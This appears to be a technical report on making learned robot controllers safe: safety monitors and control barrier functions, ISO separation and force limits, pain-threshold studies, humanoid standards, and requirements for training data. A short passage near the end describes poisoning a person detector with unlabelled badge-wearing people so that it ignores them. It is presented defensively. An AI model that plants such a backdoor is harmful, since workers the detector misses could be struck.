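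One design switches between two controllers. The learned model drives the robot while a monitor checks for danger. If the monitor finds any, it hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified by ordinary methods. On a wheeled robot, the simple controller may only need to brake. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent harm. If braking takes half a metre, switching when the robot is 20 centimetres from a person is too late. An assessor then has to examine the monitor, the simple controller and the brakes, but not the millions or billions of parameters in the learned model.

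Switching is abrupt, so other designs correct the model's commands continuously. The best-known mathematical tool for this is the control barrier function. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The guard then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γ · h(x),

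where dh/dt is how fast h changes under the command and γ is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When h reaches zero, at the edge of the safe region, it may not fall any further. If the robot starts in a safe state and the inequality always holds, then after time t the value of h is at least h(0) · e^(−γt). This is never negative, so the robot never leaves the safe region, whatever commands the learned model produces.

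If a command would violate the inequality, the guard replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it. *From bits to atoms* cites work by Ames, Xu, Grizzle and colleagues that formulates this as a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that the robot's computer solves at every control step.

Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 1 metre from a worker who is standing still. If d is the distance in metres and v the robot's speed towards the worker, then h = d − 1 and dh/dt = −v. With γ = 0.5 per second, the inequality becomes v ≤ 0.5 · (d − 1). The robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 4 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and it must stand still at 1 metre. If the model commands 1.2 metres per second, the guard leaves the command unchanged at 4 metres and cuts it to 0.5 metres per second at 2 metres.

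This guarantee is mathematically proven, which testing could never achieve for the model itself, but it only holds for the situation the engineers described. If the worker walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, then dh/dt = −v − 1, and at 3 metres the highest permitted speed is zero. If the worker comes any closer, the robot has to reverse, which may be impossible with a shelf behind it. Engineers can instead define a stationary robot as safe even if somebody walks up to it, but they then have to account for braking time and for people who move unexpectedly.

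### Trustworthy sensing and unnecessary stops

A guard needs data on where people are. In the barrier example, the proof depends on d. If d comes from the learned person detector, the guard does not protect the one person in 1,000 whom the detector misses. It calculates a safe speed for an empty aisle, so the robot can satisfy the inequality and still hit the worker. The guard therefore protects people from the picking model's errors but not from the detector's.

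The usual remedy is a sensor that doesn't have to recognise people. A safety laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam and can stop the robot for any object inside a set zone. Makers sell such scanners with an established performance level, so a guard built on one can reach level d without the learned detector. However, the scanner also stops the robot for carts and stray boxes. A robot that passed 60 parked carts per hour and lost ten seconds at each would spend ten minutes of every hour waiting, which would give staff a good reason to shrink the zone or bypass the scanner.

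TR 5469 warns that if the guards limiting a model's output are too simple, the robot's behaviour resembles that of the limiter and the benefit of the learned model disappears. It also describes the safe regions from barrier functions as typically conservative, and suggests using those regions to decide when to switch to a conventional stabilising controller.

A learned detector is much easier to defend if it can slow or stop the robot but never cancel a stop from the scanner. If it then misses a worker, the worker loses some additional protection but keeps the basic protection. Letting the detector overrule the scanner would keep the robot moving when the detector classifies an obstacle as a cart, but it would also put the detector back at level A1. A worker kneeling beside a cart might look like part of it, and the detector's mistake would then cancel the stop.

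There is a reasonable case for giving learned parts a larger role in safety. A scanner that measures in a single plane near the floor can miss an arm reaching down from a ladder, but a camera could see it. Kindermann (2025), writing in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* as a head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, says that anyone defending AI in a safety function today would be asked why they took the risk. Kindermann expects that at some point they could instead be asked why they hadn't used AI that would have prevented the accident. For the warehouse robot, adding the camera's warnings to a conventional stop provides part of this benefit before there is a way to certify the detector.

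A guard also needs a safe state to bring the robot into. The Siemens engineers tested this with a Unitree G1 humanoid that moves small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. Conveyors enclose most of the cell, and a light curtain covers the open side. When somebody crosses the curtain, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio, and if the connection fails, the robot is supposed to stand still by itself. Established methods can assess everything up to the point where the command leaves the controller. After that, walking software running on a computer without a safety rating has to keep the robot upright, and the engineers could not assign a failure rate to this step. They also added an obstacle stop that uses the robot's onboard laser sensor, but left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level or its independence.

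### Why two detectors can miss the same person

A maker who wants to keep the learned detector in the safety function might install a second one and have the robot stop if either detects a person. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million approaches. At ten approaches per hour, this gives 0.00001 misses per hour, still ten times the ceiling for level d.

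The misses are unlikely to be independent, however. Two detectors that learned from similar images will tend to overlook the same crouching worker in the same dim corner. Let p be the miss rate of each detector and β the share of its misses that both have in common. If the remaining misses are independent, then

P(both miss) = β · p + ((1 − β) · p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The pair therefore misses about one person in 10,000, so the second detector reduces misses by a factor of ten instead of 1,000. That gives 0.001 misses per hour, which is 1,000 times the ceiling. If half of the misses are shared, the pair misses one person in 2,000, only half as many as a single detector.

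Redundant hardware has the same problem, since one power surge can destroy two relays. The Siemens engineers use a 10% common-cause factor for redundant hardware in their cross-check and call it conservative. There is no reason to assume it is also conservative for learned models. Two relays from different factories share little beyond their surroundings, but two detectors from different makers may share training images, labelling rules and even an underlying model that both makers downloaded.

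Two relays are also easier to check against each other than two detectors. If one relay opens and the other stays closed, the controller can detect a fault. If two detectors disagree about whether a person is present, the disagreement doesn't show which is right, so the robot has to stop. It therefore makes nearly all the unnecessary stops that either detector would cause alone.

TR 5469 recommends making redundant models as different as possible, with separate development teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. A maker who relies on redundancy should also show through verification, validation and simulation that the models do not share failures. For the warehouse robot, the assessor would need to see how often both detectors missed the same person, because this cannot be calculated from their separate miss rates. Pairing the camera with a laser scanner removes the shared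 training images, but both sensors still depend on light, so thick dust in the aisle could impair them at the same time.

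## Limits on force, speed and distance near people

Even with a guard around the picking model, engineers still have to decide how close the arm may come to a person and how hard it may touch one. Standards for industrial robots give two ways for people to work beside a robot that moves by itself. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before contact. With power and force limiting, contact may happen, but the robot has to be slow, light or soft enough for a person's body to tolerate it.

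### What ISO 10218 took over from ISO/TS 15066

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, named both methods in its 2011 edition but gave no details. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added the details in 2016. ISO (2025) then moved most of that specification into Part 2 of the new ISO 10218, the part for companies that build robots into working installations.

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The formula for the separation distance is now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must use it. The contact limits and the method for measuring contact are in informative annexes, which offer guidance. But the main text refers to the limits and requires the installer to measure forces and pressures, so an installer who chose other values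 would have to justify them.

The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) warns that people who believe "collaborative robots" are safe by design may install inadequate controls.

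Warehouses count as industrial environments under the standard, but it covers only working adults. It also excludes hazards from the driving of a mobile platform that carries an arm. It therefore applies to the warehouse robot's arm, while ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers the base.

### How far away the arm has to stop

Suppose the base is parked and the arm is reaching for a box when a worker walks towards it. The protective separation distance S is the smallest gap at which the arm can still stop before the two meet:

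S = v_h · (t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + b + C + z.

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the arm's speed towards the person. The reaction time t_r runs from detection to the start of braking, and t_s is the time the arm then needs to stop. The table contains explanations of the terms, with invented values for the robot.

| Term | What it covers | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| v_h · (t_r + t_s) | The person's movement until the arm stands still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
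| v_r · t_r | The arm's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| b | The arm's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the zone undetected | 0 m |
| z | Uncertainty about the positions of the person and the arm | 0.10 m |
| S | Total | 0.99 m |

Setting C to zero understates the required distance. For a light curtain, C is 8 · (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with d = 30 would add about 13 centimetres.

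The person's speed affects the required distance most. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, uses 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand, which would raise the total to 1.15 metres. In a laboratory test, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. With that value, the warehouse robot would need 0.67 metres, but a worker who lunged to catch a falling box could reach the arm before it stopped.

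If the stop depends on the learned person detector, which takes 0.3 seconds longer than a conventional sensor to process its images, the reaction time rises to 0.4 seconds and the distance to 1.77 metres. Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres, because the person and the arm both keep moving. Brakes that stopped the arm in half the time and distance would shorten the 1.77 metres by only 32 centimetres. Halving the arm's speed helps more, reducing the distance to 1.22 metres with the same deceleration. The maker has to use the longest delay, not the average, and so has to treat a detector that usually responds in 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes 0.4 as taking 0.4 seconds.

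The formula assumes that the sensor detects the person, so a generous distance does not make up for a missed worker.

Because the distance depends on speed, a robot can slow down before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot's speed falls linearly across the warning field, from normal at the outer edge to zero at the inner edge.

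A more elaborate version in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) surrounds each link of the arm with an imaginary sphere. The system recalculates the spheres ten times per second and enlarges them when the arm speeds up. Production took 11% longer than with no safety interventions, a smaller delay than with a conventional rule that ties speed to distance.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

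People can't stay separated from a robot during tasks such as handing it a box, so contact limits apply instead. These limits depend on whether the body part can move away. Contact is transient when the robot's arm bumps into somebody who recoils, and quasi-static when it clamps a person's hand or arm against something solid. ISO/TS 15066 treats contacts shorter than half a second as transient and allows at least twice the force and pressure permitted in quasi-static contact.

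To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers picture the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. The spring stores the most energy when both masses move at the same speed. Let m_R and m_H be the masses, k the stiffness of the spring and F the force limit. Zanella and colleagues derive

½ · μ · v² = F² / (2k), where μ = m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H),

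so the highest permitted speed is v = F / √(μ · k).

Suppose the robot's arm and a worker's forearm each act like a mass of 4 kilograms, the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre and the force limit is 170 newtons. Then μ is 2 kilograms and the robot may move at 0.60 metres per second. Carrying a heavy box that triples the robot's effective mass lowers the allowed speed only to 0.49 metres per second, because the worker's forearm can still move when hit. If the robot carries no box but a shelf behind the worker keeps the forearm from moving, μ rises to 4 kilograms. With a lower limit of 100 newtons for clamping, the robot may then move at 0.25 metres per second, and its motors must stop pushing on contact.

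The effective mass also depends on the arm's posture. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used 0.5 metres per second as a borderline speed because, by this calculation, the contact force at that speed exceeds a 280-newton limit in some arm positions but not others. A learned model determines the arm's postures during operation, so the maker has to either set the speed limit for the worst posture or have a separate controller calculate it as the arm moves.

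### Whose pain set the limits

The limits in the new ISO 10218 are unchanged from 2016. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a small test piece against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The force limits have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as preliminary estimates from the literature.

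Behrens and colleagues therefore tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. They imitated clamping with a hand-cranked device that pressed into the body at 1 millimetre per second until the volunteer felt slight pain and pressed a switch. They imitated impacts with a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms that struck the same point repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said stop. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because it lies close to essential nerves. The table gives some of the limits that Behrens and colleagues propose for blunt contact.

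| Body part | Clamping | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 110 N | 150 N |
| Base of the neck, at the spine | 50 N | 70 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Forearm muscle | 100 N | 170 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |

These results cast doubt on the rule that a body can bear twice as much force in a brief impact as in clamping. On average, the impact limits for blunt contact were 1.8 times the clamping limits, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7. At the base of the neck, doubling the clamping limit would permit 100 newtons, whereas the impact limit in these results was 70.

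The limits also do not keep most people free of pain. The proposed values, like the pressure limits for clamping in ISO/TS 15066, are at the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds, so about three in four people would feel some pain at that level. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* likewise reports that pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits and became unbearable above them. Very few of the subjects who continued to the most pain they could bear had even minor bruises.

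Early findings suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. Behrens and colleagues therefore ask whether limits based on pain, which make robots slow, are too cautious. But they know of only one pilot study that examined the onset of injury in several people, which is too little evidence to justify higher limits.

The pressure limits may even be too high. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz test with a control group of eleven people. The Mainz thresholds were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs, and nearly seven times as high at the abdomen. The group was small, and both teams had to estimate some of the pressure at the edges of the test piece. However, *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on 90 Korean men, with results much closer to the lower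 values. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which reports impact tests with 37 people, attributes such differences to the contact conditions and calls for a method of combining the studies.

The volunteers also don't represent everyone a robot may meet. Mainz tested healthy adults, and Park and colleagues tested only men. Behrens and colleagues accepted people aged 16 to 67 and excluded those with health conditions that could cause complications or bias the results. Children and people over 67 are missing, so these limits are a poor basis for a robot in a shop or a care home. The proposed limits may not suit every warehouse either, because they assume a workforce that is 70% male, and men had higher thresholds than women at many points on the body. A packing station staffed mainly by women would need lower limits.

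### Measuring a collision

Installers check robots by running them into a measuring device, because they can't test every robot on volunteers. They mount the device where a person could be hit or clamped. A spring in it imitates the stiffness of a body region, a layer of damping material imitates soft tissue, and sensors record force and pressure. If the contact ends in clamping, the peak force in the first half second must stay below the transient limit, and the force after that must stay below the quasi-static limit. The new ISO 10218 includes guidance on springs, damping materials, calibration and worst-case tests. ISO/PAS 5672 partly standardises how to record the results.

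COVR, an EU-funded project, published step-by-step protocols for testing the safety of robots near people. It grouped the tests by what the robot must do to protect a person, such as keep a safe distance or limit the energy of a contact, so that makers of different kinds of robot can use similar procedures.

The installer still has to choose where to measure. Hartmann and colleagues note that this takes experience and suggest using simulations to find where forces are likely to be highest. An ordinary robot follows a programmed path, so there are fewer places to check. The warehouse robot, guided by its picking model, may reach for the same box along a different path each time, so a few test collisions on observed paths are weak evidence that forces will stay within limits on other paths. It is better to have a conventional controller enforce a speed limit and a restricted space, and then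 measure at the highest speed and in the worst posture that this controller allows.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

All these remedies depend on the robot being able to stop and stay still. A walking robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power to protect someone nearby may make the robot fall on them.

Stopping a robot abruptly can also be unsafe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the Siemens study of a Unitree G1, explains that a sudden halt can tip the robot over. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, and the engineers put the longest total response at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the width of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell.

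Even this figure assumes a working radio link. If the link fails, the safety system may wait up to 0.19 seconds before it reacts, which brings the total to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person, and it can topple roughly as far as it is tall.

The engineers interrupted the connection twelve times, and the robot stopped and kept its balance every time. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still pass all twelve trials more than a quarter of the time. Until better evidence exists, the study recommends limiting walking speed to what the balance controller can recover from and physically protecting people in case the robot falls.

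### The drafts for balancing and service robots

No existing standard fully covers walking robots in factories. A new ISO project, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close this gap. In its proposal for the project, ISO noted that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that must balance actively, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, and that ISO 13482 does not apply in industry.

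| Standard | Robots covered | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots, without the hazards of mobility | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal or commercial use | 2014 edition published, revision awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Committee draft |

The draft of ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to ISO, these include two-legged and four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. A second part is planned to cover their installation. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025. If the group meets it, the standard will appear about 18 months after the EU's Machinery Regulation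 starts to apply. DIN lists ISO 25785-1 as a planned European standard.

Novanta reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. This makes sense while designs are changing so quickly, but an assessor can only check an outcome if there is a way to measure it. *Realizing Humanoid Robot Standards* (2025), a workshop at Humanoids 2025 in Seoul, still listed how to measure stability among the open research questions.

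The revision of ISO 13482 widens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including commercial ones. According to ISO, the revision bases safety requirements on the conditions of physical contact and adds information on functional safety. The final draft dates from July 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/FDIS 13482*, a page from the Serbian standards body. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes*, a summary of a buyers' guide, reported in September 2026 that neither this revision nor ISO 25785-1 had been published. It adds that the same humanoid can come under different standards depending on whether it works on a production line or as a service robot.

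### Strain, surprise and over-trust

A robot that stays within every distance and force limit can still harm the people beside it through stress, and EU law requires manufacturers to reduce that stress too. ISO 10218 has contact limits for 29 body regions, but none of its annexes is devoted to mental strain. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most also concentrate on physical safety, with less attention to social and ethical aspects such as trust.

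Surprise affects even the physical limits. Behrens and colleagues gave their volunteers sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds, because people who see an impact coming may tense their muscles, which can change the result significantly. They also note that emotional factors can shift a person's pain threshold. A tired or startled packer may therefore feel pain at a different force from a relaxed laboratory volunteer. The packer may also jump back from an unexpected movement into the path of a pallet truck. An arm whose learned controller varies its path makes surprises more likely, because co-workers cannot get to know its movements.

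Over-trust is the opposite problem. Robinette and colleagues tested it in 2016 with a guide robot, artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half of them had just seen it guide people badly. The result shows that people may keep relying on a robot after seeing it fail, although an evacuation differs from warehouse work. The warehouse robot's stop function needs only performance level d because an alert person can usually step aside. Workers who trust the robot completely may stop watching it, and the maker would then have to reconsider that judgement.

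China plans to regulate the emotional effects of humanoid robots directly. In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 周 and 张 (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency that the industry ministry is seeking comments until 9 December on a planned mandatory standard for the ethical design of humanoids. The standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding users that it is a robot, get their confirmation before intimate physical contact and have a single control for switching off its emotional mode. It would forbid humanoids from encouraging emotional dependence. The ministry is also consulting on eight other mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety.

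## Requirements for the data a robot learns from

Limits on force and distance only help if the robot detects the person. The warehouse robot's detector learned to do this from labelled images, which replace the specification nobody could write. If no image shows a crouching worker, the detector may miss crouching workers however carefully engineers train it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error at an early stage can spread to later stages by changing their inputs. An assessor therefore has good reason to start with the data.

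### From hazards to required images

The maker first writes down the operational domain. The hazards then determine where the detector needs the most data. For example, if the robot could hit a worker kneeling beside a cart, the maker could require 2,000 images of at least 100 different people kneeling, partly hidden by carts, taken at the height of the robot's cameras from 1 to 8 metres away. An assessor can check this by counting, but could not check a requirement for "varied images of people" that way. The maker also has to justify the number, for example by showing that the miss rate for kneeling people stopped falling well before the 2,000th image.

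Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, propose a systematic way to turn hazards into training data. Engineers list everything that needs protection, the ways each item could be harmed, and the events that would lead to that harm. For each chain of events, a simulator generates thousands of labelled scenes with different lighting, postures and camera positions, which engineers use to train the model further. In the paper's example, a humanoid in a kindergarten must place objects at least 10 centimetres from the edge of a table, in case a child bumps into the table. The simulator labels each placement as safe or as a violation.

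The proposal includes no experiments, so its benefit is unproven. In the example, a can 11 centimetres from the edge counts as safe even if a running child would knock it down. The model can only learn the 10-centimetre rule, so someone still has to find out whether that distance protects children.

Each later step in preparing the data also leaves something to inspect.

| Step | What the maker does | What an assessor can inspect |
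|---|---|---|
| Specify | States the domain and derives data requirements | Whether every relevant hazard has led to a requirement |
| Collect | Records or generates examples | Places, dates, sensors and people, and any discarded recordings |
| Label | Marks people and their positions | Labelling rules, a random sample of labels, disagreements between labellers |
| Split | Separates training data from test data | Whether the same person or recording appears in both |
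| Check | Compares the data with the requirements | Counts for each condition, and reasons for accepting gaps |
| Freeze | Fixes a numbered version | Whether the training run used exactly these files |
| Release | Hands over the version with its record | Intended use, known gaps and change history |

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

The AMLAS method, from the University of York, has four criteria for a dataset, including relevance and completeness. Relevance is how well the examples match the operational domain. For example, images from ceiling cameras show people from above, so they are of little use to a robot whose cameras are a metre off the floor. Completeness means that the data covers the conditions the robot will meet.

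Accuracy depends largely on the labels, and the labelling rules have to cover awkward cases. If labellers outline only a worker's torso, the robot may learn to measure its distance from the torso even when an outstretched hand is half a metre closer.

Balance concerns how many examples each condition gets. In the original warehouse, one approach in a hundred comes from a crouching person, so a representative sample of 10,000 images would contain only about 100 crouching people. The maker can add more, but the test set then no longer reflects how often people crouch in the warehouse. Suppose the detector misses 5 of 5,000 upright people and 500 of 5,000 crouching people. The unweighted miss rate is about 5%, but weighting the two groups by how often they occur gives 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.2%. An assessor needs both the weighted average and the separate rates, because the average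 alone doesn't show the greater danger to people who crouch.

The AI Act has similar criteria, though its data rules will apply to machinery only through the planned delegated acts. According to Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), the data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and gaps. VDE's *Data requirements under the EU AI Act* (2026), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, omits the phrase "to the best extent possible". The phrase makes a big difference because no large set of robot data is free of errors, and it allows a maker to accept a gap if there is a good reason for it.

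### Covering every pair of conditions

Completeness is difficult because combinations of conditions multiply. The table lists six conditions for the person detector, with four values each.

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Posture | Upright, crouching, kneeling, on a ladder |
| Light | Bright, dim, flickering, from behind |
| Clothing | Dark, light, patterned, high-visibility |
| Distance | 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres |
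| Hidden part of the body | None, a quarter, half, three quarters |
| Equipment | None, box, cart, pallet truck |

These give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Filming 50 people for two minutes in each would produce about 6,800 hours of recordings. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from automated driving of about $180 per hour for real sensor data and $2.20 for simulated data. At those prices, the real recordings would cost about $1.2 million and the simulated ones about $15,000. Prices for a warehouse robot will differ, but a gap this large makes simulation very tempting.

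A less demanding goal is to cover every pair of values. Six conditions with four values each form 15 pairs of conditions, and each of these has 16 combinations of values, which makes 240 in total. A single scene covers 15 combinations, so about two dozen well-chosen scenes can cover all 240. If 50 people each do every scene, at two minutes per scene, this takes about 40 hours. A few combinations are impossible, such as standing on a ladder while driving a pallet truck, and the maker should list these.

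Pairwise coverage misses problems that need three or more conditions at once. The six conditions have 1,280 combinations of three values, and 24 scenes can contain at most 480 of them. The data may include kneeling people in dim light, kneeling people in dark clothes, and dark clothes in dim light, but no kneeling person in dark clothes in dim light. A worker like this is barely visible, and the detector could miss them almost every time even though the data covers all 240 pairs.

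Software testers use pairwise coverage because many faults in ordinary programs depend on only one or two settings. There is less reason to expect this of a camera-based detector, since poor light, dark clothing and an unusual posture each make a person harder to recognise. The maker should therefore also cover combinations of three or more conditions that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous. Coverage is measured only against the listed conditions, so if nobody thought to list mirrors or wet floors, the data can reach full coverage without containing any reflections.

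### Variety and amount

Large datasets differ greatly in variety. According to Liu and colleagues, DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations, contains 350 hours from 564 scenes, while AgiBot World contains 2,976 hours from 106 scenes. That averages about 37 minutes per scene in DROID and 28 hours in AgiBot World. Liu and colleagues argue that another thousand demonstrations by the same robot in the same room may improve performance there but do little for general ability.

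A formula from survey statistics shows why repetition adds so little. If a dataset has n images in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between images in the same group, its effective size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

If ρ is 0.2 and 10,000 test images show 20 workers 500 times each, they provide as much information about the average miss rate as 99 independent images. If they show 500 workers 20 times each, they provide as much as about 2,080 independent images. The formula applies to measuring an average, so it is only a rough guide to how much a model learns in training.

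The maker can test directly how variety in the training data affects performance. It could train one version of the picking model on 1,000 demonstrations from one aisle and another on 1,000 demonstrations spread over 20 aisles, then test both in an aisle that neither dataset includes. Because the datasets are the same size, a difference in success would suggest that variety matters. An assessor could reasonably ask for this comparison before accepting a claim that the dataset is large enough.

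### Where robot data comes from

Much of the data for robot arms comes from people who steer the arm by remote control while the system records images and movements. These demonstrations capture real friction and contact, but also the operator's habits. A skilled operator rarely lets a box slip, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from a slip. Makers who try to improve data quality by deleting failed attempts leave even fewer of these examples.

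Logs from working robots are cheaper and show real conditions, but only those that the existing controller leads the robot into. For example, a robot that always stops 2 metres from people will never record anyone at 1 metre. Videos of people cover far more tasks than robots have performed, but they don't record how hard a hand grips, and a gripper cannot copy every hand movement.

Simulated and generated scenes can show accidents that would be too dangerous to stage, and the simulator provides every person's exact position. But simulated people move only as their programming or models allow, and generated images can contain impossible shadows or limbs. The difference between simulation and reality may be large. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) reports that accuracy drops from 95% in a controlled laboratory to 60% in the field, but it cites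 no study for these figures, so they should not be used to set a limit.

The right share of simulated data depends on the simulator and the task. To find it, the maker can train one detector on real images alone and others with increasing numbers of simulated images added, then test them all on the same real test images. If the miss rate for kneeling people starts to rise as simulated images are added, the detectors are probably learning patterns that exist only in the simulator.

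Real data can also be misleading if its sensors' clocks are not synchronised. Liu and colleagues cite a case in which a difference of 849 milliseconds between two machines' clocks changed an estimated speed from 6.30 to 2.34 metres per second. Much smaller differences matter in a warehouse. If the maker takes distance labels from a laser scanner whose clock is a tenth of a second off the camera's, the labels for a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second can be wrong by up to 16 centimetres. A test would not reveal the error if the test data came from the same sensors. The dataset therefore needs a record of how the maker synchronised and calibrated the sensors.

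### Label errors and leaked test data

Wrong labels in the test data can hide dangerous failures. For example, a test set might show 10,000 people, including 50 half hidden in shadow whom the labellers overlooked. Suppose the detector misses 40 of those 50 and ten of the 9,950 labelled people. The test counts only the last ten as misses, which gives a miss rate of about one in 1,000, when the true rate is one in 200. When the detector finds the other ten unlabelled people, the test counts those detections as false alarms.

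Labellers and detectors tend to struggle with the same images, so their errors are unlikely to cancel out. A second labeller helps, and a laser scanner can find people both labellers missed. The way experts settle disagreements also matters. For example, a model for reading eye scans made 30% fewer errors when the three specialists who provided its reference labels resolved their differences instead of taking a majority vote.

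Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. A camera that takes 30 images per second records 300 nearly identical images of a ten-second walk. If the maker assigns one image in five to the test set at random, about 96% of the test images will come directly before or after a training image. The detector can then score well by recognising a particular worker in a particular aisle. To prevent this, the maker should split the data by recording and by person, and keep some aisles entirely for testing.

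Developers can also cause leakage by testing repeatedly and fixing whatever fails. AMLAS therefore separates the developers' own test data from verification data, which the developers do not see. Those who collect the verification data look for realistic situations in which the model might fail. If developers saw that data, they could train the model to pass those cases without correcting the general weakness.

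### Tampering and tracing

Somebody with access to the data could also damage it on purpose, which engineers call poisoning. For example, an attacker could add 200 images of people wearing a certain badge and leave those people unlabelled, so that the detector learns to ignore anyone with the badge. If nobody in the test images wears the badge, the detector's test score may not change.

Freezing the dataset gives partial protection. For each file, the maker calculates a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file changes. An assessor can then confirm that the training run used the same files the maker had checked, but not that those files were clean. For that, the assessor needs to know where each file came from and who could edit it.

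A lineage record connects each version of the model to the dataset version, recordings, labellers and processing scripts behind it. Scripts belong in the record because one mistake in a script can affect every file. In a workflow that Liu and colleagues describe, automation cut one stage of building a dataset from 926 seconds to 26, which also leaves people less opportunity to notice an error. After an accident like the forklift accident the trade unionists imagined, a lineage record would at least let investigators find the images the braking system learned from. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore report that accountability is particularly hard to demonstrate when data from robots in service goes back into training, and suggest that standards set a minimum for lineage records.

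Inspecting the data can conflict with privacy, because images of the warehouse show identifiable staff. VDE notes that notified bodies may need access to training and test data, and that makers need a legal basis and safeguards for sharing it. It suggests anonymisation as one safeguard, but a detector trained on blurred faces may work less well on real ones. It seems better for the assessor to examine a sample of the original files on the maker's premises.

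### What the standards cover

The most general documents are in the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning, which includes terms, quality measures, a process that covers labelling, and guidance on governance. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), contains the requirements for managing data quality, but it does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics. A company could therefore meet Part 3 and still fail to include kneeling workers in its data requirements.

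ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) connects data more closely to safety. Its dataset life cycle starts with a safety analysis and continues through requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In the warehouse example, verification would confirm that the 2,000 images of kneeling people exist, and validation would examine whether they match conditions in the real aisles. The specification is the best available model for makers of warehouse robots because it begins with what could go wrong, although it doesn't apply to their machines.

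The draft European standard prEN 18284 is meant to support the AI Act's data rules. According to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These criteria are close to the four AMLAS tests. Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for the standard, outlined the draft as it stood in June 2025. It treated raw data and labels separately, with clauses on poisoning for each, and included a clause on the "semantic independence" of test data. That term fits the leakage problem because two images can differ in every pixel and still show the same worker in the same aisle.

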